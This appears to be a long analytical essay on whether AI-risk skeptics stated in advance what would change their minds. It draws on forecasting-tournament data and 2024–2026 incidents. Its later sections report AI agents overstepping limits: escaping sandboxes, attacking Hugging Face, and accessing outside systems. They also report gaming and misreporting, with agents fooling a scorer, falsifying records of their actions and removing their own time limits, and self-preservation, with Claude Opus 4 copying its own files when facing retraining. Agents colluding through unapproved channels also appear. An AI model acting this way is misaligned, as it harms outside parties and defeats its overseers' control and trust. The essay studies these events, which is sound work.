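Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, avoids the problem by arguing that AI may already have reached something like AGI. Yet he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he would put human extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". He called the risk "made-up", a product of science fiction, and contrasted it with real ones such as biological warfare and perhaps nuclear war. No exam result would undercut his position, because he has already granted most of what an exam could show. But a capable AI could help someone wage biological warfare, so the risks he contrasts aren't clearly separate. He also doesn't name any evidence that would make extinction by AI seem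 likelier to him, so a critic can't tell what would change his mind.

| Person | Statement | Kind | Met by late 2026? | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence is more than 25 years away, beyond the foreseeable horizon | Timing argument | Not refuted, but many forecasts of advanced AI now fall within 25 years | In 2020 he replaced the date with warning signs and explained why |
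| Oren Etzioni, 2020 | Worry is premature until canaries start dying | Explicit condition | Conversation: yes. Cars: arguable. Own learning problems: partly. Doctors: no | Calls agents tools; supports regulation and limits on their access |
| Andrew Ng, quoted in 2020 | Fear of evil AI is like fear of overpopulation on Mars | Timing argument | No threshold to meet | Etzioni, not Ng, tied it to the canaries |
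| Yann LeCun | Language models are a dead end | Capability claim | Not shown to be wrong | Calls centralized control the biggest danger |
| Arvind Narayanan, 2025 | A general assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment | Explicit condition, about pace | Not by early 2026 | None due before the deadline |
| Steven Pinker, by Alexander's account | AI was unlikely to get more intelligent than it already was | Capability claim | Proved wrong, if Alexander describes it fairly | Argues that intelligence is not a single quantity |
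| Jerry Kaplan, 2026 | AI may be close to AGI, and extinction is about as likely as aliens landing | Risk skepticism with no condition | Nothing to meet | None needed |

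## What skeptical forecasters said in advance would change their minds

A group of anonymous skeptics left a much better record of what would change their minds than Pinker or Kaplan did. In April and May 2023 they considered 37 possible events, including an AI solving a famous mathematical problem and an AI killing thousands of people. They estimated how likely each event was, then how likely they would consider an AI catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't.

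Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published these numbers in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute report that supplied the earlier example of a skeptic who would more than triple her estimate of 1%. They published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project grew out of a disagreement that the Institute had failed to resolve the year before. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organizers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and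 that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics.

So the organizers ran a smaller, more intensive version. They recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

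Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

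Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

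Such stubbornness is common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars usually had results from a joint study, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments about events decades away, so it would have been surprising if many forecasters had changed sides.

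### The same AI with a different ending

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, which the organizers defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%.

As calculated earlier, the skeptics' forecasts imply about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI comes. The same calculation gives about 23% for the concerned group. The groups differed by two percentage points on the chance that powerful AI would come, but by a factor of about 170 on the chance that it would bring catastrophe if it did.

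An invented example shows how far off a ratio of two medians can be. Suppose three skeptics put the chance of powerful AI at 50%, 90% and 99%, and the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, 0.01% and 1%, respectively. Dividing the median chance of catastrophe (0.12%) by the median chance of powerful AI (90%) again gives 0.13%. But the three skeptics' individual risks of catastrophe given powerful AI are 0.24%, 0.01% and 1%, so the true median is 0.24%. An error of this size would be serious if the groups' estimates were close, but it can't account for a factor of 170.

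These forecasters' skepticism about the risk depends partly on timing. The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Apparently the skeptics expected AI to outdo people at most mental work this century but to take another 350 years or so to displace them. One skeptic, whom the report calls James, wrote that his view of the risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

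The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. If AI went from matching people to far surpassing them within a decade, these skeptics would lose one of their main reasons for expecting a safe century.

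The skeptical forecasters also worried about some risks this century. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in human well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. Several called their own extinction estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project found its focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. The commenter was about as worried about AI overall as the concerned group, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. The complaint is reasonable, but the two groups still disagree about this century when disaster is defined more broadly. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned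 participant gave 32%.

### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues compared cruxes by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to improve her forecast on another. Here, the forecast was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The value depends on how far each answer would move her forecast and how likely she thinks each answer is. A question about a shocking event may have little value if she considers the event almost impossible, because she expects to learn only that it didn't happen.

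A question has no value if a forecaster would give the same estimate whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of the project's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic called Eve, who put the chance of AI doom at 3%. She saw a 15% chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, she would still put the chance of doom at 3%.

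The measure also depends on how uncertain a person is initially. Suppose an oracle could reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Its answer would be worth about seventy times as much to someone who puts the chance at 25% as to someone who puts it at 0.1% and is already almost sure the answer is no. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers expressed the value of each question as a percentage of the value of the oracle's answer.

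By that standard, none of the questions due for an answer by 2030 had much value. The best one for the skeptics as a group had a median value of 1.15% of the oracle's answer, and the best one for the concerned group had 2.43%. When the researchers picked the most valuable question for each person separately, the median rose to 9.5% among skeptics and 5.3% among the concerned. Most participants could therefore name an event that would teach them something, but the event differed from person to person.

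### Feats that would not have alarmed them

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. "Risk" means the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% | 16% |
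| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| AI alone writes five review articles and five top-ten apps | 5% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |
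| AI sways a democratic election of its own accord | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 2% | 20% | 20.9% |
| AI causes a disaster, then a larger one within three years | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 5% | 17% | 23.38% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 16.67% |

The coding question is closest to the argument between the skeptic and her friend about the program-writing AI. Both groups expected AI to manage it. The concerned group would have put the risk at 25% if it did and 16% if it didn't, so for them the result was evidence about danger. The skeptics' median was 0.12% either way. If the skeptic is like these forecasters, she predicted in 2023 that seeing AI write good programs would not make her more worried. She also satisfies Yudkowsky's rule about evidence, because AI's failure would not have reassured her. Her friend may think she should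 be more worried because he would be.

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on two lists, David Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics thought a success twice as likely as the concerned group did, and it would hardly have changed their estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was lower assuming a success than assuming a failure. It is hard to say why, because the participants spent only about ten minutes on this question and gave brief reasons.

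The questions about economic growth and AI-written articles and apps were among six that had no value for the median person in either group. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and they didn't find 4% very surprising, since the American economy had grown that fast during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Asking about the articles and apps had no value for the median skeptic even though the table shows 0.20% and 0.10%. This is possible because the researchers calculated each person's value before taking the median.

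The organizers also asked whether, by 2070, world output in some year would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. This was the most valuable question for the concerned group. But participants disagreed, even within each group, about what such a boom would mean. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous.

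### An AI that avoids being switched off

The skeptics would have reacted more strongly to AI behaving badly or being able to escape control than to AI being skilled at human work. Three such events in the table would each have raised their median estimate at least tenfold, to 1% or a little more. The skeptics stated these conditions in advance and tied them to danger, so they count as conditions for alarm. But most of the skeptics thought these events very unlikely, and even if one had happened, their estimates would still have been far below the concerned group's.

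The hypothetical event that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was a finding by an evaluator of AI systems. The organizers named ARC Evals, since renamed METR, which tests whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. Participants had to say whether, by December 31, 2030, ARC Evals "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that state-of-the-art models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

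Under the detailed rules, a model must show these abilities in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The evaluator decides what counts as effective, and if several evaluators disagree, a panel will try to determine what most of them believe. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought that the last ability, evading shutdown, was much harder than the others on one reading. Developers design frontier models for specialized hardware, so evading shutdown in this sense would take a team of engineers if humans did it.

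The organizers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. For 49 pairs, one of two versions of this question reduced disagreement the most, but the reduction was small. In a typical pair, the skeptic, called Blake, put the risk at 0.20%, and the concerned participant, called Yael, put it at 22.9%. If the evaluator found the three abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If it didn't, Blake would go to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, so the researchers used a figure in between, about 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that figure, the pair could expect to end up about one percentage point closer.

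Most of that convergence would come from concerned people becoming less worried after years without bad news. The median skeptic's tenfold increase contributes little because that skeptic gave only a 1% chance to the result that would prompt it. Even if the result came, it probably wouldn't bring the skeptics round, since the median skeptic's estimate would rise only to 1%, still far from 20%.

Only one skeptic, James, said that the three abilities were unlikely to be dangerous. He pointed out that a model might barely have them, might never use them outside a test, and might not harm anyone if it did. He also expected people to strengthen their safeguards after finding that a model had these abilities. If he repeats this argument after a positive result, he can't be accused of inventing an excuse, although the argument may still be wrong.

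The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer. Others would have been slightly relieved, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. Someone who becomes calmer after a frightening finding may therefore be reassured that evaluators were able to detect the problem.

### Waiting for the other superforecasters

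The most valuable question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, who were people like themselves, would when asked again in 2030 give a median estimate of 5% or more for extinction by AI before 2100. The median skeptic would put that risk at 1% if the answer was yes and at 0.02% if it was no.

The concerned group's favorite among the questions due by 2030 was similar. It was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe had halved. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if they said so and about 32% if they didn't. The median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate. A skeptic called Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

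Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared. This is sensible as long as some of those people are looking at the evidence for themselves. But nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. If every superforecaster waited for the others, they could each take the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the students in the smoke-filled room did. This condition for alarm is clear and easy to check, but an outsider can't use it to judge whether the superforecasters are right to be calm.

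### How firm the promises are

Each group had only 11 people, so the rankings could easily have come out differently. When the researchers simulated other groups by drawing repeatedly from the same participants, the skeptics' top question ranked above any given other question about 75% of the time, but the order of many lower questions was mostly noise. The organizers had also chosen participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians doesn't show how far apart AI researchers or superforecasters are in general.

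Some answers changed when people had more time. The organizers asked about the two escalating disasters twice, once allowing about ten minutes and once about an hour. The first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second had to be ten times as bad. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% in the quick round but 17% in the longer one, which was lower than their estimate if no disasters occurred. The skeptics' estimate rose from 0.32% to 1.30%. They also reacted more strongly to the evaluator's finding when they had an hour, estimating 1.00% instead of 0.25%. So the quick forecasts, which include most of those in the table, may understate how much some events would worry the skeptics.

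People may also mispredict their own reactions. The concerned group didn't expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much, yet a few of them became substantially less worried during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Carlsmith had made a similar mistake about how frightening advanced AI would feel when it arrived. A skeptic who says an event would raise her estimate to 1% might raise it to 5% when the event happens, or might not change it at all.

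Forecasters' answers also depend on how they interpret the question's wording. Suppose they are asked how much their views would change if an AI resisted being shut down. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may imagine a harmless program that technically qualifies, and say her view would change only slightly. Someone more worried may imagine an AI holding off a government. Their answers could differ greatly even if they would react identically to the same event. If the event turns out to be serious, the skeptic shouldn't treat her answer as a limit on how much to change her view, because she was imagining a milder event.

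Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several of these events happened together, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how they would respond. This gap matters because the events are likely to happen together. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% would move to 1% after either the evaluator's finding alone or an AI swaying an election alone. The answers these skeptics put on record don't show how far both events together would move her. She would reach about 9% if the two were entirely separate pieces of evidence, but would stay at 1% if she learned nothing from the election that she hadn't already learned from the evaluator.

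### Wrong about the Olympiad

The skeptics' conditional promises can't be scored until the events happen or the deadlines pass, but many of the simpler forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be scored already. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gave the results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in various fields.

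Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given the results AI achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. They had given a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 a probability of 2.3%. Their average across the four was 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

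This is a poor record on capability, and forecasters who relied on slow progress should say so. But across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

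The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. The results therefore don't show that people who were wrong about AI's progress must be wrong about its dangers, or that the superforecasters' low risk estimates are right because their forecasts are generally accurate. But the accuracy scores seem to combine AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, so they could hide a connection between skill at forecasting AI and worry about it.

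The Olympiad result should matter most to skeptics who rely on a long wait between powerful AI and AI that displaces humans. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to take thirteen years to win the gold medal, but it took three. If the skeptics' date of 2450 were wrong in the same proportion, the correct date would be about 2120. There is no reason to expect the two errors to match, and 2120 is still after 2100. But the closer the date is to 2100, the harder it is to defend a risk of 0.12% by that year on the grounds that displacement is far off.

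More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### When AI speeds up its own research

A pilot survey that METR published in August 2025 separates doubt about AI's abilities from doubt about its harms more cleanly than either earlier project. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI would greatly speed up AI research and what would happen to the world if it did.

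The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. They were to measure progress by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match a newer model. This measure counts better methods as well as bigger machines. The experts' median estimate of the chance of such a tripling of speed was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

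Much of this disagreement was about what AI would be able to do. When the forecasters assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median forecast was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. They agreed that they would learn much less from AI's success at day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. The superforecasters were therefore willing to change their minds about the pace of AI if it passed a hard enough test of skill.

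They remained far apart on the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups' estimates rose by similar ratios when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the superforecasters had started so low that theirs rose very little in absolute terms.

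The forecasters' written reasons help explain the difference. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI. They thought that even if a machine could do a month of research better than any scientist, human intervention and physical obstacles, such as the need to build power stations, would prevent the extreme outcomes.

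METR warns that the results are only suggestive, because the sample was small and the experts were not representative of the field. On several questions the participants' answers differed by a factor of hundreds or more, so replacing one or two people could have changed the median considerably. Still, the disagreement about harm is similar to the one in the 2023 project, where two groups that both expected powerful AI disagreed about what it would do.

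## When the condition was an AI's conduct and not its skill

The skeptical forecasters of 2023 said that dangerous conduct by an AI would worry them far more than skill, and several complained that the case for catastrophe was all theory. One, Gus, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change this group's views, though arguments had hardly changed them.

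Narayanan and Kapoor can respond to exam results by saying that a gold medal in mathematics has little to do with danger. A skeptic who asked for a demonstration of dangerous conduct would find it much harder to say that about AI agents that break out of a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. That skeptic must either become more worried or explain why these events don't count.

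### Two dull escapes

Scott Alexander had considered such explanations two years earlier. His September 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* described two incidents that sounded frightening until examined closely.

One involved an "AI scientist" from the Japanese startup Sakana, a program that ran computer experiments and wrote papers about them. Its makers gave it a time limit, and when it couldn't finish a good paper in time, it edited its own code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel, who examined the case, wasn't impressed. The program worked by showing a language model an error and prompting it for a fix. Here the error was that time had run out, so the model deleted the time limit. Nobody had tried to stop it from changing its own code.

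The other involved OpenAI's model o1. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file, but a mistake in the test setup had put the file out of reach. The model found a badly configured part of the system and used it to create a new test environment that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign, but added that it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the supposed tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Alexander thought the testers had told a hacking AI to hack and had forgotten to say that their own computers were off limits.

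Alexander recalled that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers never programmed and didn't want, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, he wrote, AI had done all of these, and every case was boring. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, had declared its love for a reporter and tried to break up his marriage, which seemed more like buggy code than a revolt. Alexander suspected that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and hide this from their programmers, and people treat it as one more job for the security department.

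He didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. "I can't even say this is wrong," he wrote, because each explanation had been reasonable. It would have been silly to announce that someone had solved intelligence when ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s, "treated" its first patient, and it would be silly to fear that GPT-4 had turned evil because it invents references. He also named no skeptic who had promised to be alarmed by anything on the 2010 list. His essay therefore describes how a whole society could move a goalpost through a series of sensible steps, without showing that any individual did.

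The error, if there is one, comes from treating weak evidence as no evidence. Suppose a skeptic sees a 1% chance that advanced AI will tend to escape human control, and each incident is 1.2 times as likely if AI will have that tendency as if it won't. One incident should raise her estimate only to 1.2%, which she may round back to 1%. Ten independent incidents should multiply the odds by about six and raise her estimate to nearly 6%, but if she rounds down after each one, she will still be at 1%. Real incidents are seldom independent, since many have the same cause, such as a badly built test, so ten reports may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, but that is still some evidence.

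### From staged tests to a real break-in

In 2025 the main evidence still came from tests arranged by researchers. That April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that split self-replication into component skills, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files, and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute still concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. They struggled with obstacles such as identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably, and in the real world an AI would have to complete every step in a row. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the scores and the conclusion may not hold for current models.

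Anthropic reported another staged case the same year, which Casey Newton recalls in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The company's model Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its own files after testers led it to believe that a hostile party would retrain it. Testers had also supplied the threat in the case of the chatbot that Geoffrey Hinton cited.

An unstaged incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had reduced their usual safeguards to do so. Some of the agents got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, Hugging Face counted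 more than 17,000 actions by the attacker over several days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and together the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers. But they acted on the assumption that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't switched on. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early reports had described an AI stealing the answers to its test.

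This finding about motive has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report. To read more than a thousand very long records, they relied on AI tools that they called often unreliable. The agents' written reasoning also may not show why they acted as they did. But the finding doesn't depend on that reasoning alone, because agents that already had the answers had little need to steal them.

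At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations in three incidents during testing. It blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which had left the model with internet access. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise because its instructions said it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could go. The institute adds that Claude continued after its reasoning had flagged a problem.

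The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. In September, Willison (2026) noted the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI's agents, this time on public wikis.

### "Zero concerns"

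Yann LeCun was unmoved, telling Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the interview, in which he blamed the rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test software. El Destape's *Está delirando* adds that, in his view, the agents did what their makers had designed them to do and better security could have prevented the trouble. He was more worried that big companies would shape regulation to keep out competitors.

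In July, the computer scientist Cal Newport reached a similar verdict in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* He argued that such a system is meant to break through network restrictions and into servers, and that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". He cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". He thought people in cybersecurity had reason to pay attention, but that for everyone else "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened".

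Others blamed OpenAI but were not much reassured by that. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the incident a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility" in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argued that OpenAI benefits from talk of autonomous machines, because it excuses the people in charge and makes the product sound powerful. In a piece for Bitdefender, the security writer Graham Cluley made the same complaint about headlines. When Scientific American asked Alan Woodward whether the agent had run amok, he said no.

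Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, made the argument most carefully in a reply to Yoshua Bengio that appears in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Bengio had called the attack a "wake-up call" about agents that cheat and deceive. Dignum answered that such behavior is evidence about the developer's tests and safeguards, "not about an emergent will by the software". She feared that blaming the agent would make these incidents look inevitable and turn attention to technical research, even though governments could require testing before release and make companies liable for foreseeable harm.

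None of these people refers to an earlier promise to worry if an AI escaped, so none has visibly broken one. LeCun argued in 2019 that AI wouldn't want to dominate anyone, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that these agents did. But the objection to his argument was that an AI could do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, and hundreds of these agents attacked a company while pursuing an ordinary goal, a good score. LeCun's reply that they did what they were designed to do is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

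### "How misalignment was always going to work"

Alexander returned to the subject in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. This time he began by listing the excuses himself: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, it might have botched the environment, and AIs had been cheating on tests for years. He then argued that none of this made the event any less a case of misalignment, because "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" In the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, the AI is also only doing what someone told it to do.

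He also pointed to a more specific prediction. Critics had thought that language models made the paperclip story obsolete, since a model that imitates a nice person would be nice. The AI Futures Project replied in its scenario *AI 2027* that the niceness would last only until companies trained models heavily on completing long tasks, which would make them pursue success in ways nobody intended. Alexander called the Hugging Face attack a textbook example of this. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours likewise wrote in *'Warning shots' for AI* that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality", though it acknowledged that the incidents had done no significant damage.

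The two readings explain the same facts differently.

| What happened | Read as a faulty set-up | Read as predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got onto the internet | OpenAI failed to isolate them | They looked for a way out when their tasks were impossible |
| They attacked Hugging Face | They were hacking systems with reduced safeguards | Nobody had told them to hack that company |
| They worked together | OpenAI had trained a model to collaborate | They collaborated through a channel that nobody had approved |
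| Claude entered real systems | A misunderstanding left it online | Another company's model also went too far |

Most of this table contains no contradiction. OpenAI can be to blame for leaving its models unattended, and the models can still be partly outside its control. The lack of supervision explains how the attack happened, but not whether the models are dangerous. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, made this point in reply to people who told him that software has no intentions. He was less persuaded by people who called the attack a marketing stunt, since OpenAI had hacked a partner, failed to notice for days and attracted the attention of the police.

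The readings differ more in what they predict. If the main problem was that OpenAI told hacking systems to hack, similar behavior should be rare in other kinds of work. A reader commenting on Newport's later post quoted evidence against this prediction from OpenAI's report. In May, an agent whose spreadsheet task required files it couldn't reach tried to get onto the internet. Another agent, which lacked a scientific database it needed, left a note asking other agents to supply it. Neither agent had a hacking task, but both had impossible tasks and worked in environments that didn't fully contain them, so these cases don't show what agents would do in a well-run test.

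The word "predicted" also needs care, because a forecast that AI will pursue its goals in ways its makers dislike is so broad that many incidents would fit it. A fit is therefore only weak confirmation. The details surprised even the people who were most worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about. She had expected a few agents to steal answers, but not that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or go to such lengths to falsify records of their actions. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she said that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, and critics needn't share her feeling about it. Her surprise is better evidence, because it shows that the behavior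 went beyond what a well-informed and worried person thought likely.

### Whom a sloppy company should reassure

Whether the faulty set-up reading is a reason for calm, as people often suggest, depends on why a person was calm before. Narayanan and Kapoor were calm mainly because they expected people to keep AI under control. The skeptical forecaster James likewise thought in 2023 that AI experts understated the guardrails people would build. For anyone who reasons this way, a report that a leading AI company neglected basic precautions with a system it knew could hack is bad news, because it is evidence that the guardrails are weaker than they expected.

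The same people can find some support in the incident. Hugging Face noticed the attack and used a freely available AI model to investigate and defend itself, which fits the view that defenders improve along with attackers. The damage was small, and the remedy, better isolation, is well understood. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took a similar view, telling CBS News that "engineers can make mistakes". But if skilled engineers make mistakes like this under competitive pressure, they will probably make more.

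The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) suggests a bleaker version of the same reading. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" to mean a failure that complicated, tightly connected systems will eventually produce, however careful their operators are. Such an accident can happen without a machine rebelling, but better procedures won't reliably prevent the next one.

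### Has the forecasters' condition been met?

The clearest condition about conduct is the evaluator's finding that would have raised the skeptical forecasters' median risk estimate tenfold. The evaluator would have to find that leading models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild", and the condition is met only if the finding covers all three.

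The 2026 incidents come closest to meeting the condition on resources. OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and to other people's systems, and the Institute for Security and Technology classed Claude's behavior as unauthorized resource acquisition. The public accounts describe agents attacking outside systems but not replicating by copying their own models onto them. Many of the agents' runs simply ended on July 12, and Alexander still listed as an open question whether such an AI would resist if OpenAI tried to turn it off. He also cited policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and a truly rogue AI that has left its servers and is acting to avoid human control.

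METR is the evaluator that the question names, but its investigators' main findings concern scale, coordination and motive, not these three abilities. The UK institute, which has similar objectives, concluded in 2025 that the models it tested weren't a credible threat. The condition has not been met so far, so a critic who says that the skeptics got their demonstration and ignored it is wrong about this condition.

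The condition may soon be met. Cotra thinks that within about six months of August 2026, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Even that might not settle whether the condition has been met, because agents hiding on their own maker's computers are arguably not "in the wild".

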